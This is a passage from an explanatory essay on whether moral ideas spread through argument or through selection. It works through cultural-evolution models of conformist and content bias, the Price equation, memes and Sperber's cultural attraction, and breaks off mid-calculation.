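# Argument and selection in the spread of moral ideas

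## When does a moral idea spread by argument, and when by selection?

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, habits and skills become more or less common as people learn them from one another. The field took shape in the 1970s and early 1980s, when a handful of researchers began applying mathematical models from population genetics to things that people learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) cites as typical Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people pick up from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning. This definition covers moral beliefs as well as recipes, but people argue far more about moral beliefs and tend to think they hold them because of the arguments. If so, the history of morality is largely a history of persuasion. But some moral ideas may instead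 have spread because they were easy to copy, remember or pass on, with the arguments making little difference.

### One town, three stories

Suppose that in a town of ten thousand people, 10% believe that eating meat is wrong. Ten years later 40% do.

Perhaps the believers argued that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a slight benefit, that farm animals suffer seriously, and that most people in the town gain only slightly from eating meat, since they could eat well without it. Their neighbours thought this over, looked for a flaw, didn't find one and changed their minds.

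Or perhaps a doctor gave up meat. Friends who admired her did the same, then people who admired those friends did too, and nobody asked for a reason.

The idea that eating meat is wrong may have spread because its slogan was easy to remember. "Meat is murder" is three words long, while the rival view, that eating meat is fine if the animal lived decently and died quickly, takes a whole sentence with two conditions. People may have remembered the slogan, repeated it, and come to believe it through repetition.

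A simple calculation shows how hard it is to tell these stories apart from the outside. Suppose that each year everyone who doesn't hold the belief has one serious conversation about food with a randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour holds the belief, there is a one in five chance that the other person adopts it. Nobody switches back. In the first year, 90% of the town doesn't hold the belief, a tenth of those people meet a believer, and a fifth of those meetings succeed, which adds 1.8 percentage points. The yearly gain then grows because meetings with believers become more common. About 14% of the town holds the belief after two years, 22% after five and 38% after nine, and the share passes 40% in the tenth.

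The calculation gives the same curve whatever the "one in five" stands for. It could be the fraction of listeners whom the argument convinces, the fraction who happen to be talking to someone they admire enough to copy, or the fraction who remember the slogan.

*Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Henrich, 2001) uses a more general model of the same kind, in which a single number represents both the appeal of a practice and the prestige of the people who have adopted it. The model always produces an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. Researchers typically find S-curves too when they track real innovations, from hybrid corn among Iowa farmers to not smoking among Americans. The town's decade corresponds to the lower part of such a curve.

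### How much a curve can show

The curve has a different shape if people learn alone. Suppose the townspeople never discuss meat, and each year 4% of those who still think it acceptable decide through private reflection that it isn't. The belief again goes from 10% to 40% in ten years, but the largest gain (3.6 points) comes in the first year, and the gains then shrink because fewer people are left to change their minds. Henrich found that curves of this shape are rare in the literature. He concluded that people adopt new behaviours mostly by selectively copying others, and less by trial and error or by privately weighing pros and cons.

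The abundance of S-curves is evidence neither for nor against persuasion. Henrich's solitary learner gets information straight from the environment, like a farmer who plants a test patch of new wheat and measures the yield, whereas a moral argument usually arrives in conversation. An argument that convinces one listener in five will produce the same S-curve as a haircut that one admirer in five copies.

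Researchers who study the spread of products and habits have often run into this difficulty, which is called equifinality. *Equifinality in empirical studies of cultural transmission* explains that different mechanisms or starting points can lead to the same final state. *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) adds that data on individuals do not automatically solve the problem, because similar people tend to associate with each other (homophily). If the doctor's friends all give up meat within a year of her, they may have copied her. They may also have been the sort of people who were going to give it up anyway, which is partly why they were her friends.

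A moral idea may spread without contact between people. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, showed that the usual pattern of adoption fits both social learning and a model in which people differ only in how readily they adopt, for instance because some are richer. In the town, meat substitutes might have become cheaper each year, making the moral case against meat easier to accept.

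Ideas can also change as they spread. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population whose members each held a trait with a value from 0 to 100, starting at around 10. The population reached the top of the scale when newcomers preferred to copy the highest value available, and also when they copied people at random but tended to increase the value they had copied. Mesoudi concludes that the spread of a tool, a folk tale or a religious belief does not by itself show that selection was responsible. Many of the townspeople could have picked up the milder idea that factory farms are cruel, and then each strengthened it into "eating meat is wrong" on their own.

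Young (2007) argued in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that contagion, social influence and social learning each leave a characteristic "footprint" on how adoption speeds up and slows down. By contagion he means that people adopt on contact with an adopter, by social influence that they adopt once enough others have, and by social learning that they adopt once they see enough evidence among earlier adopters to be convinced. Social learning is the closest of the three to argument, so a reliable footprint for it would be valuable. But Young says that such an analysis "is not an identification strategy" and cannot replace good data on individuals.

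Applications of the idea support his caution. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) applied Young's method to records of home solar installations. The curve counted against inertia (people getting round to it in their own time) as the sole driver and was consistent with spread from household to household. It did not show whether neighbours compared electricity bills or just admired the panels next door. *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues, 2014) went somewhat further, using two centuries of written texts to distinguish changes driven mainly from outside, such as German spelling reforms, from changes driven mainly by speakers influencing one another, such as the regularisation of most of the verbs studied. A good enough curve for the town might similarly show whether a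 national campaign or local talk drove the change, but not whether the talk contained any good reasons.

### Two senses of selection

*Cultural variants* are competing ideas, norms or practices that people acquire from one another, such as the belief that eating meat is wrong and the belief that it is fine if the animal lived well. An argument's *persuasiveness* is its measured tendency to change the minds of people who meet it, whatever its merits. If one listener in five changes their mind, its persuasiveness is one in five. An argument is *sound* if its conclusion follows from its premises and those premises are true. For example, "all mammals feel pain, pigs are mammals, therefore pigs feel pain" is sound provided that all mammals do feel pain.

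Writers on culture use the word "selection" in two ways, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has separated. *Selection in the weak sense* is any process in which people's choices among ideas change how common each idea is. In *Enquire within*, Heyes (2018) gives the example of shoppers who use durable bags because they understand that these are better for the environment. *Selection in the strong sense* is a process that makes better ideas more common even though the people choosing do not see why they are better. Her example is a novice who copies the boat-builder with the biggest fleet. Fleets stay big when their boats don't sink, so the novice will probably end up with a good design without needing to know why it is good.

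Persuasion is selection in the weak sense, since the townspeople heard two views and chose one. Copying the doctor is selection too, and so is the spread of the slogan, if repeating a line one happens to remember counts as choosing. Argument and selection in this sense don't compete as explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about science. A change of theory can be described as a struggle between memes (units of culture that supposedly copy themselves, as genes do), and the same events can be described as scientists accepting and rejecting theories for their explanatory power and elegance. The three stories about the town differ in what people were responding to when they chose.

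The dispute is about the strong sense of selection, since someone who adopts a belief because they grasp a good reason for it sees why it is better. Whether persuasion can still be selection in this sense is a philosophical question, and the answer depends on how much the people choosing understand.

### Why morality is harder than boats

Strong selection requires that *better* ideas become more common. Everyone knows roughly what makes a boat better, and even the builder of a boat that sinks would agree that it is a bad one. In mathematics, a sceptic can check a proof line by line. So if acceptance of a boat design or a theorem rises from 10% to 40%, an observer can find out whether the change was an improvement without asking how it happened.

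The belief about meat has no agreed test of this kind. Heyes counts one variant as better than another if it does a better job "with respect to human purposes", and moral disputes are in large part about those purposes. A vegetarian will say that the town has made progress, a cattle farmer may say that it has followed a fad, and no measurement that both accept in advance will settle the matter.

The features that help a moral idea to spread may also have little to do with whether it is right. In science the two overlap quite a lot: predictive power makes a hypothesis popular and is also a reason to believe it. *Intuitive Theories and the Cultural Evolution of Morality* (2024) proposes that people's everyday theories of what makes actions right and characters good succeed to the extent that they take little mental effort or improve the reputation of those who hold them. Neither property is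 a reason to think a theory correct. (Neither is a reason to think it false, either. A true moral principle might well be simple, and it might make its holders look good.)

### What anyone can still check

Even so, a good deal about the town's change of mind is open to checking by people who disagree about meat.

They can start by checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In the argument about suffering, it doesn't. The premises are about causing suffering and the conclusion is about eating, but a person who eats a leftover sausage that would otherwise be thrown away causes no suffering by doing so. The argument needs another premise, perhaps that buying meat pays for more animals to be farmed, and then it supports a conclusion about buying. They can check the factual premises next. Vets and biologists can say something about how much farm animals suffer, and dieticians can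 say whether the townspeople could eat well without meat. If people dispute the moral premise, that causing serious suffering for a slight benefit is wrong, they can set it aside and still grade the rest. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer could agree that an argument is sound as far as anyone can check, or that it is hopeless.

We should also ask whether the belief would have spread as well if the argument for it had been bad. To find out, we could divide the town into three groups at random. The first hears the argument about suffering, with the gap repaired. The second hears, from equally likeable speakers, that gorillas eat almost no meat and are extremely strong, and that eating meat is therefore wrong. The third hears only the claim that eating meat is wrong. If the belief reaches 40% in every group, the arguments made no difference. If it reaches 40% in both groups that heard an argument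 but stays near 10% in the third, people wanted a reason but didn't much care which one, so argument spread the belief but its soundness played no part. We would have some sign that people were responding to the quality of the reasoning only if the belief spread much less in the gorilla group than in the first group, and even then we would want to repeat the trial with a bad argument that sounds less silly.

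This counterfactual question can mislead in two ways. First, the argument may have convinced people whom the doctor's example would have won over a year later. In that case the argument spread the belief, even though the belief would have spread without it. Second, both explanations can be partly true. Suppose the doctor gave up meat because of the argument, and everyone else gave it up because of the doctor. Almost nobody in the town weighed any reasons, but a bad argument would have failed to convince the doctor, and the others would have had no example to copy. So it makes sense to ask the question both about each person who changed their mind and about the town as a whole, since the answers may differ.

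### Why the answer matters

People usually trust a change of view more if it came from good reasons than from copying or a catchy phrase, and this is sensible. Three thousand people in the town have changed their minds about eating meat. If each of them looked for a hole in the argument and failed to find one, the argument has withstood about three thousand attempts to refute it (somewhat fewer in effect, since they all talk to each other), and the six thousand who still see nothing wrong with meat have a reason to take another look. If all three thousand copied the doctor, the argument has withstood one attempt at most. If the slogan changed their minds, the poll is evidence only that the slogan is catchy.

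Copying can be sensible. Patients follow medical advice they can't evaluate, and novice boat-builders do well by imitating others. But the people they rely on have track records, and it is much less clear what would count as a track record in morality. If a moral belief spread by slogan, its popularity isn't much evidence for it, though the belief may still be true.

Nobody can run the three-group trial on a whole society, so we have to rely on less complete evidence. Historians can study what drove the abolition of slavery and the softening of manners, and decades of opinion polls show which sides of moral disputes have gained ground. Experimenters have more control, because they can give a good or bad argument to people, or to AI systems that argue with one another, and count how many switch sides.

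## Models of biased copying: dual-inheritance theory

Much of the mathematics of cultural evolution rests on the idea that people inherit in two ways. They get their genes from two parents at conception, and they pick up skills, beliefs and norms from many people throughout their lives. Boyd and Richerson developed this idea into *dual-inheritance theory* in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and Joseph Henrich later extended the theory.

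Genes and culture affect each other. Genes influence what people are inclined to learn. For example, people evolved a liking for fatty food long ago, and Henrich notes that cooking oil now spreads quickly even through remote villages that no advertising reaches. What people learn in turn affects who survives and has children, and so which genes become common. But a behaviour can help pass on culture without helping to pass on genes, or the reverse. Boyd and Richerson, writing in the journal *Zygon*, score each behaviour separately on how well it passes on genes and how well it passes on culture. A celibate priest scores zero for genes but may score very high for culture.

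### Five forces

Boyd and Richerson use the word "forces" for the processes that make a cultural variant more or less common. One of them is *guided variation*, in which people change an idea by their own learning or reasoning before they pass it on. A woman in the town might learn from her parents that eating meat is fine, read about pig farming, decide that eating pork is wrong and raise her children on the new view. In the models, her children copy her whatever she believes, so all the change comes from her thinking. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, point out that this force could work even in a town where everybody started with the same opinion. If everyone's reasoning went the same way, the town would soon converge on a new one.

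*Content bias* is the tendency to adopt an idea because of what it says. It needs disagreement, because nobody can adopt a view that no one around them holds. Henrich suggests in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* that people favour ideas they can act on, ideas that stir their emotions, and ideas that fit what they already believe. There is some evidence for each. Children in Los Angeles and in the Ecuadorian Amazon remember whether an unfamiliar animal is dangerous better than they remember its name or diet, and urban legends spread better when they are plausible and disgusting.

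The theory accounts for arguments mainly by how well they fit with what people already believe. Someone who already thinks that farm animals suffer, and that causing suffering for a slight benefit is wrong, will find that the case against buying meat fits. Bad arguments can fit too. Henrich gives the example of a person who believes that a spring ritual improves the harvest, and who therefore finds it easier to believe that a similar ritual helps women to conceive, which is a poor argument by analogy. Henrich writes that "persuasion or opinion change is merely one kind of cultural transmission". The theory can treat persuasion that way, but only by leaving out whether the reasons were good.

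With *prestige bias*, people copy those they admire, whatever the idea. Americans will shave their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan does. Henrich's 2001 paper on S-curves also describes a more telling case from the Netherlands, where small farmers copied the methods of prestigious large-scale farmers even when those methods were clearly wrong for a small farm. If the small farmers had been responding to the reasons for the methods, they would have noticed that the reasons didn't apply to them. Similarly, if the town's doctor had given up meat because of a heart condition and her healthy friends had followed, we could be fairly sure that they were copying her and not her reasoning.

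*Conformist bias* is a tendency to copy the majority disproportionately often. If 70% of a town holds a belief, newcomers who copy people at random will adopt it 70% of the time, leaving its share unchanged, while conformists will adopt it more often. Henrich's evidence includes Korean villages in which couples took up contraception. The government promoted every method equally, but there were "pill villages", "IUD villages" and "vasectomy villages". He argues that if couples had only weighed costs and benefits, the best method would have spread everywhere, or equally good methods would have been scattered at random. He may be right, but a woman whose neighbours all take the pill can ask them about side effects, which is a decent reason to choose it too.

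The last force is natural selection on the people who hold an idea, and it can work even if nobody changes their mind. If the town's vegetarians had more children than other people, and the children kept their parents' views, vegetarianism would grow. Having more pupils would have the same effect. People who follow a norm of small families pass on fewer genes, but the norm could still spread if people with few children were more likely to become teachers. The 1985 book discusses the worldwide fall in birth rates under this heading.

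Under the last three forces, a bad argument would clearly have done as well as a good one, at least for the person doing the copying. Under guided variation and content bias, it depends on what people found appealing and how carefully they thought.

### How a good argument can lose

The theory becomes more surprising when several forces act at once, and a little arithmetic is enough to see why. Let *p* be the share of people who hold an idea. Content bias changes that share in each round of copying by

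Δp = B·p(1 − p)

where *B* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much more readily people take up the idea than its rival. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that a person who lacks the idea meets someone who has it. The town's one-in-five chance of a change of mind corresponds to a *B* of 0.2.

For conformist bias, *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, works through Boyd and Richerson's derivation. Each learner looks at three people picked at random. If all three agree, the learner does as they do. If they split two to one, a learner who copied at random would side with the majority two times in three, and a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* is the strength of conformity. With *D* = 0.3 the majority wins 77% of the time instead of 67%. The share of people who hold the idea in the next round is then the sum of three terms, one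 for each kind of trio that could pass it on:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

This simplifies to *p* plus a change of

Δp = D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor (2*p* − 1) is negative when fewer than half the people hold the idea and positive when more than half do. Conformity alone therefore drives every minority view towards extinction and every majority view towards unanimity. An exactly even split lasts only until a small chance change gives one side a majority, which conformity then enlarges.

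Henrich combined the two biases in a single model. He weights them a little differently, but simply adding them makes the same point:

Δp = p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)]

With *B* = 0.2 and *D* = 0.3, the yearly changes in percentage points are as follows.

| Share who hold the idea | Change from content bias | Change from conformist bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.8 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| 16.7% | +2.8 | −2.8 | 0 |
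| 30% | +4.2 | −2.5 | +1.7 |
| 60% | +4.8 | +1.4 | +6.2 |

People prefer this idea to its rival at every point in the table, but its share shrinks when it starts at 10% and grows when it starts at 30%. The two biases cancel out when *B* + *D*(2*p* − 1) = 0, which with these numbers happens at a share of one sixth.

When people are conformists, an appealing argument can fail merely because few people hold its conclusion. The belief about meat reached 40% of the town in ten years without conformity, but with conformity and the same argument it falls from 10% to about 6% over the same period. In a neighbouring town, also conformist, where the belief started at 30%, it would reach about 66%.

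Conformity can also stop a more convincing argument in one town while a less convincing one spreads in another. If 10% of the first town holds an idea at the start, an argument for it must convince more than 24% of listeners to gain ground against conformity. If 30% of the second town holds it, the argument needs to convince only more than 12%. An argument that convinces one listener in seven would therefore spread in the second town, while one that convinces one in five would die out in the first. If we compared only these outcomes, we would wrongly conclude that the argument that spread was more convincing, and we still wouldn't know whether either was sound.

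It is unclear whether conformity is this strong. Henrich points out that governments sometimes pay people to adopt a new practice until it catches on, and that researchers often put the point where it can spread unaided at 20 to 30% of potential adopters. Iowa's farmers took nine years to bring hybrid corn to 20% and only six more to bring it to 99%. Conformity would explain both facts, but other things would too, for example if a practice becomes cheaper or easier once enough people have taken it up. Henrich thinks conformity is a small part of human psychology. Many things that are now common were once rare, and in his version of the model, nothing rare could ever spread if conformity had more than half the weight.

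### Costly displays

People consider whether a speaker believes what they are saying, as well as how many others hold a view and whether they admire those who hold it. Henrich argues that this became important once human beings could talk. Before language, a learner found out that a mushroom was good to eat by watching someone eat it. With language, a rival could say that blue mushrooms were delicious without ever eating one. Henrich proposes that natural selection protected people from being misled in this way by making them trust speakers more when those speakers do things that someone who didn't believe their claims would have good reason to avoid, such as eating the mushroom, giving away money, fasting or dying for a faith.

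He supports this with older experiments designed for other purposes. In one, a visitor offered small children an unfamiliar food. When she only put it out and said it was something to eat, 25% tasted it, and when she ate some herself, 75% did. In another series, children won tokens in a bowling game and could put some in a jar for poor children. They gave more after watching someone else give, and the effect was still visible months later. Preaching that one ought to give usually had little or no effect unless the preacher also gave.

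The bowling games don't show that moral arguments fail, because the children mostly heard exhortations, which give a listener no premises to examine. In a study that comes closer to testing arguments, adults read newspaper articles in which either a famous prosecutor or a criminal called for changes to the criminal justice system. Both speakers were more persuasive when the changes would have gone against their own interests, and a criminal who argued against his own interests had more influence than a prosecutor who argued for his. So an argument's persuasiveness depends partly on who makes it. The one-in-five figure for the argument about meat might be higher if a butcher made the argument.

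To see how such a habit could affect a whole society, Henrich modelled a belief and a costly practice. The belief might be that God is watching, and the practice sitting through long, boring services. The belief is not attractive in itself and does not help its holders succeed. But people find it more credible when they hear it from someone who attends the services, and believers find the services more worthwhile. If *b* is the extra appeal that the practice has for believers and *c* is its cost, the practice spreads once the share of believers exceeds *c*/*b*. When the extra appeal is twice the cost, for instance, more than half the population has to believe. The belief in turn spreads once enough people attend.

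When the appeal is smaller than the cost, the practice always dies out. When it is larger, the model typically has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone believes and bears the cost or nobody does. Which one a society reaches depends on where it started. A belief whose content gives it no advantage can therefore become universal and stay so. Henrich claims only that the model makes this theoretically plausible.

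A sacrifice is evidence that the speaker is sincere. If the doctor loved steak but gave it up, her friends could reasonably conclude that the argument about suffering had convinced her. That is useful to know if they can't assess the argument themselves, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound, because people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

### Competition between groups

When a model has two stable outcomes, neighbouring societies can settle on different ones. In *cultural group selection*, norms spread because the groups that hold them do better than other groups. Henrich distinguishes three ways this can happen. A group with more effective norms may conquer or absorb its neighbours, it may produce more people who carry its culture, or its neighbours may see how well it is doing and imitate it.

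Biologists have long doubted that selection between groups could do much to spread genes for altruism, because selfish individuals do better within each group and migration makes the groups more alike. Henrich argues that norms are different from genes. Where people conform, or punish those who don't, individuals do worse if they depart from the local norm, so newcomers tend to adopt it and the groups stay distinct even with some migration.

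This process can be very slow. Soltis and colleagues estimated in 1995, from records of warfare and displacement in New Guinea, that conquest, the slowest version, needs 500 to 1,000 years. Conquest could hardly explain a change of moral opinion within one lifetime, although imitation of successful neighbours might be faster. The process also favours norms that benefit the group, which could include raiding the next valley as well as sharing food with the sick. The arguments people give for such norms may have nothing to do with why the norms are common. Imitation is a partial exception, since outsiders who copy a successful group may have understood what makes it successful.

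### The Price equation

With so many forces at work, it would help to have a way of dividing up the total change among them. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that does part of this job, for genes and in principle for anything else that passes from one individual to another. Daniel Nettle, in *What is cultural evolution like?*, puts it into words: the total change in a trait is a bit due to selection plus a bit due to average transformation. In symbols,

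Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here *z* is a person's value on some trait, such as how wrong they think it is to eat meat on a scale from 0 to 10, and *z̄* is the average over everyone. *w* is a person's influence on the next round of learners, relative to the average person's. The Δ*z* on the right is the difference between what a person thinks and what their learners end up thinking. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when people with higher *z* tend to be more influential. The last term is the average of Δ*z*, weighted by influence.

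Suppose half the town is at 2 on the scale and half at 6, so the average is 4. Each newcomer learns from one person, and 60% of them choose someone at 6. If they copied exactly, their average would be 4.4, and this rise of 0.4 is the selection term. If each newcomer also thinks the matter over and ends up one point higher than the person they learned from, their average is 5.4, and the additional rise of 1 is the transformation term.

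The earlier equations are special cases of this one. If people either hold a belief or don't, *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the belief in the population, and *B* is the difference in influence between those who hold it and those who don't. Their product is the covariance. Content bias is therefore weak when nearly everyone agrees, because there is hardly any variance.

An argument can correctly be counted as either selection or transformation, depending on which earlier view we say a convert's view descends from. In the town's first year, conversation converted 180 of its ten thousand people. If each convert's view descends from that of the believer who argued with them, the thousand believers have 1,180 "descendants" (themselves and the converts). They are then more influential than average, and the whole gain of 1.8 points counts as selection. If each convert's view instead descends from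 the view they held the year before, which they altered after hearing an argument, everyone has exactly one descendant. The selection term is then zero, and the whole 1.8 points counts as transformation.

The Price equation requires us to say who descends from whom, and with ideas this is often unclear. Nettle describes how he and his colleague Melissa Bateson have for years taken up, altered and handed back each other's scientific ideas, which makes her one of her own cultural grandparents. El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, noted that researchers had no agreed formal definition of fitness or selection for culture, and used the equation to offer one. A definition makes the accounts consistent, but someone still has to decide in each case who counts as a parent.

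Sometimes the facts do favour one term. If a listener hears the argument about suffering and concludes that only factory farming is wrong, a view that nobody in the conversation held, she has altered an idea and not just chosen one. Nettle's example of change without choice among rivals is the cross-country running league in north-east England. Its committee meets after each season, discusses complaints and decides whether to amend the rules. There is only one league, so no rival sets of rules compete. When he wrote, senior women ran two laps and senior men three, and he expected pressure to make the distances equal. If the league made that change, a general moral idea about fairness between the sexes would have changed a sporting rule through discussion.

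Transmission chains, in which each participant passes material to the next as in the game of telephone, also show change without selection. Everyone learns from exactly one person and teaches exactly one, so the selection term is zero by design. Yet within half a dozen steps, random rhythms become regular and invented languages acquire grammar. Alteration alone can produce large changes, and critics of the copying models, above all the anthropologist Dan Sperber, think it accounts for most cultural change.

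### Sufficient and actual causes

A model of this kind can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome. The equations show that in a town of mild conformists, the more appealing of two moral ideas does not always win in the end, even if people keep talking. In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) say they value models because the results repeatedly overturn their intuitions. Models also help researchers keep track of the forces involved, since a force with its own term in an equation is hard to overlook.

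No model can prove that the mechanism operated in a particular case. The values 0.2 and 0.3 are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for beliefs about meat. With other values, the same equations would make the belief spread from any starting point. Richerson and Boyd admitted in 2005 that the strength of these forces in particular cases was "scarcely known". The best studies in biology, they wrote, estimate how strongly each force acts on a living population, but very few studies had done this for culture.

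Richerson and Boyd's book mentions a case where such estimates would be valuable. Gandhi led one of the great political movements of the twentieth century, had enormous prestige and made conspicuous sacrifices, yet they note that he could not persuade Hindus to reform the caste system. Conformity would explain this well, since too few people in most villages may have shared his conclusion for it to spread, however good the case for it was. But those who benefited from caste had an interest in keeping it, and some who heard his arguments may have considered them and found them unconvincing. To choose between these explanations, a historian would need to know how people responded to the same arguments in places where reform was already popular.

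## Memes, and Sperber's view that ideas are rebuilt rather than copied

Memetics starts from ideas and what makes some of them so easy to pass on, whereas dual-inheritance theory starts from people, who choose whom and what to copy. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word *meme* in *The Selfish Gene* for a unit of imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase, a way of making pots or the belief in life after death. He argued for most of the book that genes matter in evolution because they are *replicators*, things that give rise to copies of themselves. He then suggested that memes are a second kind of replicator, which pass from brain to brain when people imitate each other. People have limited time and attention, so a meme that occupies them leaves less for others.

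### Good at spreading

One of his best examples is a mistake in a song. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". In notes added in 1989, Dawkins guesses at the reason. Children learn the song by ear on New Year's Eve. If nineteen people sing the right words and one sings the wrong ones, the *s* and *k* of "sake" cut through the noise, and a child who is unsure of the words picks them up. The child doesn't prefer the new version, and nobody is better off for singing it. (He has no data on this, but he does propose an experiment: a few people could start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" and see whether it catches on.)

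Dawkins argues that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself", whereas people explaining a custom usually ask what it does for individuals, groups or genes. He calls memes "selfish" as a metaphor, since they don't want anything. If people copy one version of an idea more than another, that version becomes more common, whether or not it benefits them.

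In *The Evolution of Culture*, an essay on the science website Edge, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts memetics with a more familiar view, which treats culture as a stock of goods and people as shoppers who know what they want. On that view, Coke bottles spread around the world because more and more people prefer to buy Coke, and if advertising has fooled them, we look for the advertiser who profits. Memetics adds the possibility that something spreads without anyone profiting from it.

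Belief in hell is Dawkins's main example from religion and morals. The threat of hell frightens people into obeying the rules of their church, but he doubts that priests were clever enough to have designed it for this purpose. He thinks the idea lasted because it was so frightening. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *The Power of the Meme Meme*, describes even simpler cases, which readers sent to the *Scientific American* columnist Douglas Hofstadter. The shortest was "Copy me!", and others worked like chain letters, adding a curse on those who didn't copy them or three wishes for those who did.

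A moral argument can contain a milder version of the same instruction. Suppose two arguments against eating meat are equally convincing, but one concludes that we should stop eating it and the other adds that we should tell our neighbours to stop too. If people who accept the second argument have twice as many conversations about it, it will spread faster at first, although its reasoning about meat is no better.

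### Where Dawkins and Dennett draw the line

Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, compares religious faith to a computer virus. Most people have the religion of their parents, and if they had been born elsewhere they would believe something quite different with the same passion. He sums this up as "Epidemiology, not evidence". He argues that science is not a virus. Useful programs spread because people evaluate and recommend them, while viruses spread only because they contain the instruction to spread. Scientific ideas also face a kind of selection, but scientists select them for being testable, consistent, repeatable and well supported. We can find good reasons for a new theory's spread, even though it may sweep through a profession like measles.

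This is close to asking whether an idea would have spread as well if the argument for it had been bad. Dawkins answers no for scientific ideas and yes for religious ones.

This is reasonable enough as a claim about science, but it doesn't follow from the theory of memes. In 1976 Dawkins had written that the spread of a scientific idea depends on how acceptable scientists find it, and that counting citations would give a rough measure of its survival value. On this account, the theory of evolution and the belief in hell succeed in the same way, through their effect on the people who encounter them. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, accordingly lists scientific theories alongside religions, cults and conspiracy theories as groups of memes that survive better together than apart.

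The difference lies in the standards scientists apply. But scientists learn those standards from one another, so the standards are memes too. To explain why testing an idea is a better way of choosing than fearing hell, Dawkins has to add that tests tend to weed out false ideas. That is true, but we know it from thinking about evidence and couldn't have learned it by counting copies. The same difficulty arises at the end of *The Selfish Gene*, where Dawkins says that people can use their foresight to rebel against their memes. To do so, they have to judge the old ideas by some standard, which they presumably also learned from someone.

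His birthplace test is also too crude. Most people who believe that the earth goes round the sun learned it at school and have never checked it. They would have believed the opposite if they had been born in 1300. Their belief is still well founded, because astronomers have checked it.

Only some of Dawkins's tests apply to morality. An argument about eating meat could be consistent and have good evidence for its factual premises, but nobody can confirm its moral premise by repeating an experiment.

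Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, maintains that memes obey the laws of natural selection exactly, not just by analogy. Borrowing terms from biology, he classifies memes by their effect on the fitness of the person who holds them: *parasites* lower it, *commensals* make no difference to it and *mutualists* raise it. He adds that these categories shade into each other and that no practical test would find the exact boundaries.

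This distinction fits within an evolutionary theory, but it doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones. Suppose some villagers falsely believe that a spirit drowns anyone who swims at a certain bend in the river. If the current there is dangerous, the belief may save their children's lives, which would make it a mutualist. Now suppose a family concludes, after much thought, that they ought to hide refugees, and soldiers kill them for it. Their belief would count as a parasite, however good their reasons were.

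### Too little copying

Selection needs fairly accurate copying, and Dawkins admitted when he introduced memes that he was on "shaky ground" here. A scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it, and Dawkins said that he himself had twisted the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers for his own purposes. He answered that all biologists who understand Darwin's theory share some essence of it, and that only this essence is the meme. This makes the copying accurate by definition, but it doesn't explain how the shared part survives so much rewording.

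Dan Sperber built a rival theory on this problem. His "epidemiology of representations", proposed in *Explaining Culture* (1996), studies how people's ideas lead to speech, writing and behaviour, how these lead to ideas in other people, and why some ideas become widespread. A listener can't see the speaker's idea, so she works out what the speaker probably means from the words and what she already knows. As Acerbi and Mesoudi summarise the resulting objection to memes, selection needs a low rate of mutation, but people change ideas far too much when they pass them on.

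Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can imitate the sound but not the meaning, which she can't observe. If someone says "what a nice dog!" about a terrier, she has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. They also describe a student taking notes in a lecture. If the lecturer misspells a word on the board, the student will probably write it correctly, whereas a copying machine would have kept the mistake.

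An idea can last even if people change it all the time, because different people tend to change it in the same direction. Sperber and his colleagues call this *cultural attraction*. The version around which people's ideas cluster is an *attractor*. Children hear "red" applied to many shades, but they end up with much the same idea of a typical red because their eyes and brains make one region of the spectrum stand out. People agree less about "indigo", unless they live somewhere where indigo-dyed cloth is common.

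Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz argue in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* that an attractor is a statistical summary, like a population's life expectancy, and doesn't cause anything. The causes are *factors of attraction*, which may be inside people's heads, like colour vision, or outside them, like the cloth. They use this distinction to answer critics who find the theory circular. Saying that an idea is common because it is an attractor would be empty, like saying that the animals that survive are the survivors. Biologists avoid this by showing what advantage a particular trait gave, and attraction theorists have to show what makes people change an idea in one direction and not another.

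### A table of changes

A small example shows how attraction differs from selection. Suppose everyone in a town objects to meat, but in one of two ways. View A is that it is wrong to eat animals that suffered on farms. View B is that it is wrong to eat any animal. In each round, everyone explains their view to exactly one newcomer, and the newcomers then replace them. Some newcomers come away with a different view from their teacher's, with these probabilities:

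| Teacher's view | Newcomer ends up with A | Newcomer ends up with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If *a* is the share of people who hold A, the share in the next round is

0.9a + 0.3(1 − a)

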